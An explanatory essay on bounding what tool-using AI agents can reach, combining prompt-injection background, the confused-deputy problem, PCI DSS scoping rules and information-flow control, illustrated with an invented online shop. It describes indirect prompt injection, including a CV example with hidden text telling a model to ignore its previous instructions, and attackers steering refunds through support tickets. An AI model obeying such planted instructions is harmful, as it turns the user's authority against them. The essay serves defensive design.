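# Bounding what AI agents can reach: payment card scoping and information-flow control

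## Agents, prompt injection and the problem of reach

A tool-using agent, or agent for short, is a language model that acts in steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Unlike a chatbot, which can give a customer wrong information about a refund, an agent with access to the refund system can pay one out. Companies connect agents to email, databases, payment services and the open web, joining systems that their engineers had often kept apart. A sentence in an incoming email can then affect a payment. Systems were linked in this way before agents existed, and the payment card industry has rules for deciding which of a merchant's connected systems need protection. Computer scientists have also developed ways to track where data came from and what it may influence. Whether either practice can limit what an agent reaches depends largely on how agents work, and especially on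 their vulnerability to prompt injection.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the model and an application. The developer lists the available tools and their arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and values for its arguments. Ordinary software, usually the developer's own code, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and outputs either another request or a final answer. The model receives the tool's description and the result of the call, but not the code behind the tool, so a transcript of an agent's work may not show which other systems the tool depends on.

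Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows the text through one such agent, OpenAI's programming assistant Codex. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a request for a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt, the text that goes into the model, and the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Hundreds of tool calls can pile up this way before the model produces an answer. If the user then writes again, the earlier messages and tool calls go in along with the new message. (When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.)

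A model's context is all the text it uses to produce its next output. The context accumulates, which matters for security. A web page that an agent opened at step three can still be in the context at step forty, when the model is filling in the arguments of a payment.

### One stream of text

A model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for entries in its vocabulary. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a stranger's web page all take this form. To keep them apart, model makers wrap each passage in tags that mark its role. For Codex, Bolin lists the roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents also need a role for what their tools return. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a tool tag that marks outside content the model should take in but never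 obey.

But nothing forces the model to respect the tags. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older attack. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, a database query language, into a field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the values separate so that the database engine cannot treat a value as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without an internal distinction between data and instructions.

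Ye and colleagues tried to measure how well the tags work. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers, called role probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. Yet when applied to injected text that imitated another role, the probes assigned it to the imitated role rather than the tagged one. They also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time where measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This second result is a correlation, and a probe is an indirect instrument, but the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that role tags work as a boundary.

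### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone makes an agent follow their instructions by placing text in data that it reads. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), divides these attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the more trusted instructions of the application's designer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls only something the application will read, such as a web page, and never needs to open the application itself, and the victim is often the user.

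David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system gives a model each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has added a line of hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, the candidate has carried out an indirect injection without accessing the recruiter's system. If the system had a chat window for candidates and this candidate had typed the same line there, the injection would have been direct.

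Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, because much of their work is reading other people's text. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated it early on against the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, and warned that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". Successful attacks are no longer typically as blunt as the CV example. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of a plausible pretext to get a person to do something. A filter that looks for "ignore previous instructions" will miss these attacks, and David C advises against relying on such filters anyway, because an attacker can always rephrase.

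Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's August figures, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 3.77% of indirect ones. The Decoder reports no successful attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

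These numbers are small, but an attacker with an email account can try many times. If each attempt were independent and had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 54% of the time (1 − 0.9623²⁰). Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that resists a trick once may well resist it again, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, though not zero. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". NIST suggests that designers may want to assume that injections will sometimes work. On that assumption, what matters is how much a successful injection can do.

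### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted their compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in a system directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler could write to that directory, the operating system allowed this, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

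Nobody had broken into anything. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse any output file in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and engineers would have to update the list whenever they added one. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user's for writing the debugging output and its own licence for writing the statistics, but could not tell the operating system which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

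Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to overwrite the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

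An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding a company's power to issue refunds is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as "a mechanism of confused-deputy escalation", in which the attacker initiates an action that is carried out with the user's authority. Some writers use "confused deputy" more narrowly. The standard case in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) involves no planted text. An employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent is allowed to read the personnel database, although the employee is not. Hardy's story fits this case fairly well, since his user made a request that the compiler should have carried out with the user's permissions.

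The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect. In the compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. A model produces a refund request in a single computation over the whole context, and no line of code separates the customer's wishes from the stranger's. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what the surrounding system can do rather than trying to fix the model.

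### How far the exposure goes

Listing an agent's tools gives a first estimate of the danger. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has a similar rule of thumb, that an attacker's injection or a mistake by the model can cause anything the agent can do in response to a user's prompt. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) considers agents embedded in applications that hold a payment key, a mailbox or access to customer records, and an adversary who "controls content, not code". The adversary writes a support ticket or a product description to try to get a refund sent to an account they choose.

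But the list covers only the tools, which connect to other systems. A refund service, for example, has to communicate with a payment system. If an agent can edit a customer's record, the next program to read that record receives text that an outsider may have influenced, and the program may pass it on. Data also flows back to the agent, because it often reads from the same systems it acts on. The boundaries that engineers set around an agent can also cover less than they appear to. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the built-in shell tool; tools from other servers have to supply their own safeguards.

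An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or influence, directly or through other systems. Most systems in a company connect to most others by some route, so this definition, taken literally, could include almost everything. Counting every route is therefore useless for deciding what to protect, but counting only the agent's own tools leaves out a database one step behind them. The problem is to decide what else must count as exposed, given what an agent touches, and where the chain of connections may stop.

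One answer comes from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the security rules for organisations that handle card data. The standard covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, as well as systems that connect to them or could affect their security. Other systems are out of scope when controls isolate the card systems from them, so that compromising an outside system could not affect card data.

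Information-flow control labels each piece of data by how secret it is or how much its source is trusted, and anything a program derives from the data inherits the label. Before an action runs, the system checks the labels to decide whether the data may influence the action or leave the system through it.

### An online shop

Both methods can be tried on the same invented example, an online shop with seven components. The table lists the components to which each one can send requests or content. Arrows show these connections from sender to receiver, as in refund service → payment database. The mailbox and the web fetcher exchange messages and pages with the outside world but start with no connection to the other five. The shop then adds an eighth component, a support agent, and the last column lists the arrows it adds.

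| Component | What it does | Arrows to, before the agent | Arrows to, added with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment database | Stores card data | none | none |
| Refund service | Returns money to customers | payment database | none |
| Login server | Checks who may sign in | payment database, refund service | none |
| Customer records | Holds names, addresses and orders | login server | support agent |
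| Analytics server | Compiles sales reports | login server, customer records | none |
| Mailbox | Receives and sends the shop's email | none | support agent |
| Web fetcher | Retrieves web pages | none | support agent |
| Support agent | Answers customers | not yet present | refund service, mailbox |

When the agent reads something, the arrow in the table points from the source to the agent because the content travels that way, although the agent's request goes the other way. The arrow from the agent to the mailbox stands for outgoing mail. In a typical case, a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order in the customer records, opens the courier's tracking page through the web fetcher, calls the refund service and replies to the customer.

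## How the card standard decides which systems are in scope

PCI DSS is meant to protect card data, but much of the work of complying with it concerns systems that hold none. A merchant has to find every system through which someone could get at the data and decide where to stop looking. In the online shop, one component stores card data, and at least two of the six that do not are also in scope.

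### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Card companies including American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006, according to CardPaymentOptions' *PCI Compliance*. The Council now has 15 standards, covering subjects from payment terminals to card production, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). PCI DSS is the main standard. The Council also trains and qualifies assessors, but it does not enforce its standards.

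Payment brands, such as Mastercard, enforce the standard along with acquirers, the banks that handle a merchant's card payments. Under PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), they decide who has to comply and who has to prove it. A merchant is any organisation that accepts cards with a participating brand's logo. Its acquirer or the brands decide whether it fills in a self-assessment questionnaire or has an assessor examine its systems and write a Report on Compliance. The rules also cover companies that handle card data for others. For example, Mastercard adds such a company to its *SDP Compliant Registered Service Provider List* only after receiving the attestation from an assessment by an assessor approved by PCI SSC.

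The merchant works out its own scope and must confirm it every year. It keeps a record of how it determined the scope, and an assessor then checks whether the scope is accurate.

The current version of the standard is 4.0.1, from June 2024. Version 4.0 retired on 31 December 2024 (PCI SSC, *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*). PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) still describes 4.0.1 as the "currently-published version". The Council collected comments in June and July 2026 to help it decide whether to revise the standard, and one of its questions was about the impact of AI. It has since issued separate guidance on AI systems, announced in September (Malone, 2026, *Just Published*). The Council's blog had reported no new version of PCI DSS by 10 November, when *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) introduced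 its latest supplement.

### The definition in version 4.0.1

Scope depends on two kinds of data. Cardholder data means the full card number, together with the cardholder's name, the expiry date and the service code when these appear with it, so a list of customers' names and addresses without card numbers is not cardholder data. Sensitive authentication data means the full contents of the magnetic stripe or chip, the three- or four-digit verification code, and the PIN.

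With "card data" standing for both kinds, PCI SSC applies the requirements to:

- the cardholder data environment (CDE), which consists of
  - system components, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and
  - system components that may do none of these things but "have unrestricted connectivity to system components" that do;
- and system components, people and processes that "could impact the security of" card data.

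"System components" is a broad term. The Council's examples include servers, cloud services, software, printers, code repositories and systems that check who may log in.

The glossary doesn't define "unrestricted connectivity", but it defines a network connection as a path between devices that lets them exchange network packets. The natural reading is that connectivity is unrestricted when nothing limits which packets can pass. On that reading, an office computer that can open any connection to the payment database is part of the CDE, even if nobody has ever used it to look at a card number. The computer is outside the CDE if a firewall allows it only one kind of request.

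A system that connects to the CDE is still in scope. In version 3.2, the main definition covered everything "included in or connected to" the CDE. The main definition in 4.0.1 no longer mentions connection in this general sense, but the glossary's definition of system components does, and so do the instructions for confirming scope each year. A merchant has to identify all systems that connect to the CDE or could affect it if compromised.

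Version 4.0.1 also changed what a system must be able to affect to be in scope. According to PCI SSC's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1* (2024), the Council replaced "impact the security of the CDE" with wording about the security of the card data itself, where appropriate. It classed none of the version's changes as new or modified requirements, so it seems to have regarded this one as a clarification.

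The new wording better fits the common case of a shop that leaves payments to another company and whose own web server only sends customers to that company's payment page. The shop may have no CDE to affect, but an attacker who took over the web server could send customers to a fake page and collect their card numbers there, so the server can affect card data. A merchant would be unwise to assume that the change also removes from scope a system that could take the CDE offline without exposing any card data, because the instructions for the yearly confirmation still refer to systems that could affect the CDE.

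The test for leaving a system out of scope assumes that an attacker has already compromised it. Whether the system passes therefore depends only on its isolation from the cardholder data environment (CDE), not on how well the merchant has protected it or how unlikely an attack on it is.

Card data can also turn up in a system where nobody meant to put it. If a customer emails a card number to the shop, the shop can either include email in its CDE and secure it according to PCI DSS, or securely delete the data and take steps to prevent people from emailing card data again.

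### Ambiguity and the scoping toolkit

For years, reasonable people disagreed about what "could impact" meant. The Council set up a working group on scoping in 2009, but the group never issued its final report. In September 2012, some of its members released the Open PCI Scoping Toolkit themselves. Treasury Institute's *PCI DSS Scoping Toolkit is Released* (2012), written by someone who had played a minor part in the group, quotes them as saying that without such a tool or "unambiguous guidance" from the Council, people would keep making questionable scoping decisions. Merchants risked an expensive breach if they drew their scope too narrowly and could waste a great deal of money if they drew it too widely.

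According to the publisher's page for IT Revolution's *Open PCI Scoping Toolkit*, subjective interpretation has led to wide differences in practice among both merchants and assessors. The toolkit provides definitions, a decision tree for sorting systems into three categories, and worked scenarios. The organisation and its assessor choose the controls for each category. The toolkit's makers planned to apply it to the hardest cases they knew, including hotel front desks where payment systems share a network with guests' computers, and directory servers that handle logins for systems with card data. Forty-seven other practitioners contributed to the toolkit, but the Council did not endorse it.

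The Council's own guidance came out in December 2016, with a lightly corrected edition in May 2017. It too has three categories.

### The three categories

PCI SSC's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) sorts systems by whether they handle card data, how they connect to the cardholder data environment (CDE), and whether they affect its security. The table lists every criterion.

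| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| CDE system (any one is enough) | Stores, processes or transmits card data |
| | Is on the same network segment as a system that does, for example in the same subnet |
| Connected-to or security-impacting system (any one is enough) | Is on a different network but can connect to or access the CDE |
| | Can connect to or access the CDE via another system, such as a jump server, a machine that people log in to first in order to reach others |
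| | Can affect the configuration or security of the CDE, or how systems handle card data, as a web redirection server can |
| | Provides security services to the CDE, such as traffic filtering, software patches or authentication |
| | Supports PCI DSS requirements, as time servers and stores of audit logs do |
| | Separates the CDE from out-of-scope systems, as a firewall does |
| Out-of-scope system (all must hold) | Does not store, process or transmit card data |
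| | Is not on the same network segment as a system that does |
| | Cannot connect to or access any system in the CDE |
| | Cannot gain access to the CDE, or affect one of its security controls, via an in-scope system |
| | Meets none of the criteria for a connected-to or security-impacting system |

An assessor reads the table from the top and assigns each system only to the first category that fits. For example, a login server in the same subnet as the payment database is a CDE system, even though providing authentication would otherwise place it in the second category. Connected-to and security-impacting systems share a category, so the assessor does not have to distinguish between them.

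A system is in scope if it meets any one of the inclusion criteria, and out of scope only if it meets all five exclusion criteria. The Council treats out-of-scope systems as untrusted because nobody has checked that they are secure. They may share a network with a connected-to system if the merchant has controls that stop them from using that system to get into the CDE, and if someone validates those controls at least once a year.

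Merchants do not have to use these categories, which the Council offers as an example, and its guidance cannot override the standard. The same-segment criterion dates from version 3.2. In a traditional network, machines in one subnet can usually communicate freely, so sharing a segment is much the same as having unrestricted connectivity. The criterion fits some newer networks less well. In a service mesh, small programs called proxies sit beside each service and control which other services it may communicate with. An organisation can tag the services that handle payment data and allow only those services to communicate with one another. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) accepts this as effective segmentation without separate subnets. Two systems in the same subnet may then have no usable connection, and the wording of 4.0.1 suits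 this case better than the 2017 criterion does.

### Why so much ends up in scope

PCI SSC recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone verifies otherwise. The merchant therefore has to show that a system is isolated, and a forgotten system is in scope by default.

PCI SSC puts any system that connects to the CDE in scope, whatever the system does and whatever the connection is for. A server that connects once a night to set the database's clock is in scope, just like one that reads card numbers all day. The guidance covers connections both to and from the CDE.

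A system that can connect to the CDE stays in scope even if a firewall limits the connection to a particular port, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic. The restriction may be good security, but the system stays in scope partly so that an assessor can verify that the restriction works. The Council gives the example of a single firewall that lets certain office systems communicate with the CDE through approved ports and blocks every connection between the CDE and another network. The office systems are in scope, and only the blocking counts as segmentation that reduces scope.

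A network without adequate segmentation is called a flat network. If any system on it handles card data, every system on it is in scope. For example, if a hotel keeps card numbers on one computer and has 200 others on the same flat network, all 201 are in scope. PCI SSC's *What is the scope of a PCI DSS assessment for a network* (2012) goes further and counts all 201 as part of the CDE. The current definition of the CDE also includes them all, because the other computers have unrestricted connectivity to the one with the card numbers.

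Segmentation is optional, but this rule gives merchants a strong reason to pay for it. Besides dividing the network, a merchant needs controls built to enforce the separation and must have someone test them periodically by attacking them. A single new firewall rule that opens a connection to the CDE may bring another system or a whole network into scope.

These rules apply even to a clock server because of how attackers behave. According to the 2017 guidance, attackers often begin with a system that the merchant had considered out of scope, use it to get into others and eventually find a path to card data. They can use a connection that leads toward that data whatever its original purpose. The Council makes one large exception, for public networks such as the internet. Almost everything connects to the internet, and no merchant could secure it, so the merchant must protect its own systems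 from it.

### Connections that do not exist yet

The 2017 guidance assumes that systems last long enough to be found. By the early 2020s, many companies were renting computing power that existed only for moments at a time. The Council's member organisations chose to set up a second working group on scope in such networks. Malone (2024), in *New Information Supplement*, announced the group's guidance in September 2024. Like the 2017 guidance, it supplements the standard without replacing it.

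The supplement's most useful example is a cloud function. A developer gives a cloud provider a piece of code and its settings, which include what the code may connect to. Nothing runs until an event calls the function. The provider then creates a temporary computing environment with the connections the settings allow, and the code runs in it. If the code uses a database in the CDE, it connects to the database briefly. Between calls there is no running machine or connection, so a survey of live network traffic could easily miss the function.

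PCI SSC counts a function as connected-to, and therefore in scope, if its settings allow it to connect to a system in the cardholder data environment (CDE), even if nobody has called the function for a year. The supplement calls this "potential connectivity". A merchant has to check what its configuration permits as well as what its systems have been doing.

The supplement also covers the automated pipelines that build, test and install software. A pipeline that installs programs in the CDE is in scope, as are the accounts it uses and the code it installs. The pipeline is in scope even if it never receives a card number, because whoever controls it can change the programs that do.

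### In scope, but subject to which rules

An assessment has to cover every system in scope, but not every requirement necessarily applies to each one. PCI DSS has twelve principal requirements, each with many parts, on subjects from firewalls and stored data to physical access and staff policies. Which of them apply to a system depends on what it does and where it is.

According to PCI SSC's *Do all PCI DSS requirements apply to every system component?*, every requirement applies to a system unless someone has verified, with documented evidence, that it does not. For example, the rules for securing wireless technology do not apply to a server that demonstrably has none. The rules for storing card data do not apply to a system if the merchant verifies that it neither stores card data nor manages its storage, and that it has no access to stored card data, to encryption keys or to the means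 of encrypting and decrypting. Some requirements can apply to the network instead of to each machine, so a single intrusion-detection system may cover many servers if the assessor confirms that it does.

A merchant can skip a requirement only if it is irrelevant to the system's function or controls make it irrelevant. The merchant cannot skip it because it judges the risk to be small.

In another answer, PCI SSC (2012), the Council wrote that all connected systems should count as in scope, but that the requirements for each may vary with its function and any additional controls, such as one that prevents it from reaching card data. In its answer about unsegmented networks from the same year, the Council wrote that all requirements apply. The two answers are compatible if "all" refers to the network as a whole, since a requirement about wireless equipment cannot apply to a machine that has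 none.

The distinction makes the strict scoping rules somewhat less burdensome. The clock server is in scope, so the merchant has to keep it patched and control who can log in to it, but it may not need the protections for stored card numbers. In practice, once a system is in scope, somebody first has to examine it and write down which rules apply.

### The shop's direct connections

Suppose the shop has put its payment database on a separate network segment, behind a firewall that lets in only the refund service and the login server. The refund service sends the database an order number and an amount, and never receives a card number.

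The payment database stores card data, so it is a CDE system under the first criterion in the table, regardless of its connections.

The refund service is not a CDE system, because it handles no card data, is on a different segment, and has its connection restricted by the firewall. But it can connect to the payment database, so it is a connected-to system and is in scope, even if it only ever sends refund requests. If a developer later changed it to look up the customer's card number before each refund, it would process card data and become part of the CDE.

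The login server falls into the second category for two reasons. It connects directly to the payment database, and it provides authentication, which the guidance names as a security service. An attacker who controlled it might be able to sign in as an employee with access to card data. Even if the shop removed the direct connection, the server would remain in scope as long as the database relied on it to decide who may sign in. Being in scope does not settle whether the rules for stored card data apply to the server. The shop might find it hard to prove that they do not while the server can connect to the database.

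Without the firewall and the separate segment, the payment database, refund service, login server, customer records and analytics server would share one flat network, and all five would belong to the CDE.

With the firewall in place, the customer records and the analytics server are harder to classify. Neither holds card data or can connect directly to the payment database, but both can send requests to the login server, which can connect to it. The analytics server can also send requests to the customer records. Under the Council's default, both systems remain in scope until the shop shows that nobody could use these connections to get into the CDE or weaken its security.

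## How information-flow control tracks taint

The card standard sorts systems by their connections. Information-flow control tracks labeled data as it moves between systems, so a connection is a problem only if data with the wrong label can pass along it.

Access control, the usual way to protect a file, decides which programs may open the file, but not what they do with the contents afterwards. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain that to keep a secret with access control alone, an administrator must give access only to programs that will not leak it, and that access control cannot identify those programs.

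### Labels and the upward rule

The standard model comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). In this model, every file, variable and user has a label. For labels A and B, A ≤ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Their join, A ⊔ B, is the label of anything a program computes from data labelled A and data labelled B.

Denning derives the properties of the order ≤ and the join ⊔ from what programs can do. The order must be transitive, because if a program may copy `a` to `b` and then `b` to `c`, a rule against copying `a` directly to `c` achieves nothing. The join must be at least as high as both of its parts, because otherwise a system could permit `c := a + b` while forbidding `c := a`, although the two do the same thing when `b` is zero. Specifically, the join is the lowest label to which both parts may flow. A finite set of labels with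 these properties and a lowest label for harmless constants forms a lattice.

The security rule is then short. A program may put a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ into b only if

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ≤ label(b).

Data may move up the lattice or stay level, but never down. Because the order is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself, so nobody has to trace every path through the system. (Some policies need an order that is not transitive, for example when data may go out only through a particular checkpoint.)

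Labels can be sets of categories instead of levels on a single scale such as confidential, secret and top secret. Denning gives the example of a database with medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on someone's medical and financial records is labeled with both categories and may go only to places cleared for both.

### Secrecy and trust as mirror images

Confidentiality labels keep secrets from reaching the wrong destination, and integrity labels keep data from the wrong source out of places that need to be reliable. Biba worked out the integrity rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Under the report's strict policy, a process may read only data at least as trusted as itself and write only to places no more trusted than itself. The usual secrecy rule reverses these directions: a process may read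 only data no more secret than its own level and write only to places at least as secret.

Secrecy and trust labels fit into one lattice if "up" means more restricted (more secret or less trusted). *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) orders them this way, with low secrecy below high and trusted below untrusted. Two levels of each give four combinations.

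| Label | Example from the shop | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The published refund policy | All four labels |
| Public, untrusted | A web page | Public, untrusted; secret, untrusted |
| Secret, trusted | Stored card numbers | Secret, trusted; secret, untrusted |
| Secret, untrusted | A customer's private complaint | Secret, untrusted only |

Neither of the middle two labels may flow to the other, and their join is "secret, untrusted". If a program combines a card number with text from a web page, the result is too secret to publish and too untrusted to use in deciding a refund.

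Integrity is not an exact counterpart to confidentiality. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity by computing something wrongly, without any contact with the outside world. If a bug adds a zero to every refund, the shop pays out the wrong amounts even though all the data is trusted, and the labels don't reveal the error.

### A leak in five lines

Suppose the shop secretly flags some customers for suspected fraud. In the program below, `flagged` is secret, and anything the program sends to the customer counts as public.

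```
1  note := flagged
2  reply := false
3  if note then
4      reply := true
5  send reply to the customer
```

Line 1 contains an explicit flow because the program copies a secret value into `note`, which makes `note` secret too. Lines 3 and 4 contain an implicit flow. Whether line 4 runs depends on the flag, so `reply` ends up with the same value as the flag even though no line copies it there.

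A tracker that follows only explicit flows misses this. When line 4 assigns the constant `true` to `reply`, the tracker labels `reply` public because constants are public. Line 5 then sends the customer an exact copy of the secret.

The obvious repair, which still leaks the flag, is to give anything assigned inside a branch at least the label of the branch's condition. If the customer is flagged, `reply` becomes secret and the tracker blocks line 5. If not, line 4 never runs, `reply` stays public and the customer receives `false`. A customer who knows the program can therefore work out the flag from whether a reply arrives.

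An example by Fenton, which Denning reproduces, defeats the repaired tracker without even that telltale difference. Here `a` is the secret.

```
1  b := false
2  c := false
3  if not a then c := true
4  if not c then b := true
```

| Secret `a` | `c` after line 3 | `b` after line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| true | false, labelled public | true, labelled public |
| false | true, labelled secret | false, labelled public |

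Whatever the secret is, `b` ends up as a copy of it with a public label. The tracker raises a label only when an assignment happens, but in each run the program passes on information by skipping an assignment. In Denning's solution, a compiler works out beforehand which variables a branch could change and inserts instructions that raise their labels whether or not the program takes the branch. `c` and `b` then end up labeled secret in both runs.

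### Noninterference

Most work on what it would mean for a tracker to miss nothing builds on a definition from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). Under this definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Formally, let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issues it. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has run w, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if

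out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u) for every w and every user u in H.

In other words, H would have seen exactly the same thing if G had never touched the system.

For a single program, later researchers compare two runs. Write s ~ t if the starting states s and t agree on every public variable, though their secrets may differ. A program C is noninterfering if

s ~ t implies C(s) ~ C(t) for all s and t.

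The five-line program fails because changing only the initial value of `flagged` from true to false changes the reply the customer receives.

A tracker that monitors only one run has trouble detecting a leak because the definition concerns pairs of runs, and part of the evidence is in the run that did not take place.

For integrity, the definition replaces "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". It then requires that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted outputs. If the shop's refunds had this property, text that strangers wrote in emails or on web pages could not affect them, so a prompt injection could not cause a refund.

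### Checking a program before it runs

Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed that a compiler could check a program for bad flows. But for almost two decades, the argument that this analysis was correct remained mostly intuitive. According to Volpano and colleagues, earlier attempts at a proof attached labels to values as the program ran and showed that the analysis agreed with them, but left open whether the labels were right.

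Volpano and colleagues turned the analysis into a type system, like the rules by which a compiler refuses to add a number to a word. Each variable has a fixed label as part of its type. Two rules do most of the work:

- The program may assign an expression to a variable only if the expression's label may flow to the variable's.
- If the condition of a branch or loop has a given label, the code inside may assign only to variables with that label or a higher one.

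With `reply` declared public, the five-line program breaks the rule for branches, because line 4 assigns to a public variable under a secret condition. The compiler rejects the program before any customer writes in.

Volpano and colleagues proved that programs that pass satisfy a version of noninterference. If a program is run from two starting states that agree on every variable at or below any given label, and both runs finish, the final states also agree on those variables. The proof covers every input and uses the ordinary meaning of the program, in which values carry no labels.

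Static checking can also be more precise than run-time tracking, according to Sabelfeld and Myers. After a branch ends, the program continues to the same next statement whichever path it took, so reaching that statement reveals nothing about the condition, and the compiler can drop the raised label. A run-time tracker cannot safely drop it without information about what the other path would have done.

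The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. If another line just before line 5 reset `reply` to `false`, every customer would receive the same answer, but a typical type system would still reject line 4. No checker can avoid this entirely, because deciding exactly which programs are secure is undecidable.

A company with many customers also needs more than two levels of secrecy. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997), a label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. Suppose a customer lets the shop and the courier read her address, and the shop lets the courier and its accountant read a delivery price. A document that combines the two has both owners, and only readers allowed by both may see it. That means the courier, and also the shop if it listed itself as a reader of the price. Each owner can later relax its own restriction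 but not the other's.

Myers and Liskov designed their labels for systems too large for anyone to vet completely. In a small system, a programmer can choose to give data only to code she trusts. But that code may pass the data on, so she also has to trust everything it calls, directly or indirectly. With labels that the compiler enforces, she can give private data to a statistics package she doesn't trust and still control where the results go.

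All of this requires source code and labels that a compiler can analyze. A compiler could check the ordinary software around a language model, but the model itself has no lines like `if note then` to inspect. It is therefore safest to assume that any part of the context may influence any part of the output.

### Tracking labels at run time

Dynamic tracking uses the labels of actual data as the program runs, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which files the program will open. Its guarantees depend on whether the labels of variables are fixed or can change.

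Fenton's Data Mark Machine is an abstract computer with fixed labels. It keeps an extra label for the current point in the program, raises it on entering a branch and restores it on leaving. The machine skips an assignment if the target's label is lower than either the data's label or this extra label. In the five-line program, with `reply` fixed as public, it skips line 4 for a flagged customer, so every customer receives `false`. Denning reports Fenton's proof that, with fixed labels, this also prevents leaks from implicit flows through assignments that never run. His four-line program shows that the guarantee fails when labels can change.

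Even the fixed-label machine can leak a secret if it stops with an error when it refuses an assignment, because the error reveals that the program took the secret branch. Denning describes a program that deliberately breaks the rules so that its owner can read the secret from the log of refused operations. The machine could refuse silently, but then honest programmers would have trouble finding their mistakes. When a compiler rejects a program, the rejection reveals something about the code but nothing about the data the code would later handle.

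A tracker that follows only explicit flows guarantees much less. It may catch a program that copies a card number into an email, but an email that passes the check may still depend on the card number.

### One label for a whole process

A coarse-grained tracker does not follow data inside a program. It gives the whole process one label, the join of the labels on everything the process has read so far, and applies that label to whatever the process writes. Denning describes two early systems of this kind, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor and ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that counted every file a process had opened toward the process's label.

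This works well for the five-line program because the process becomes secret at line 1, so the tracker blocks line 5 whether or not the customer is flagged. It also suits software whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a language model, because it assumes any input may have influenced any output.

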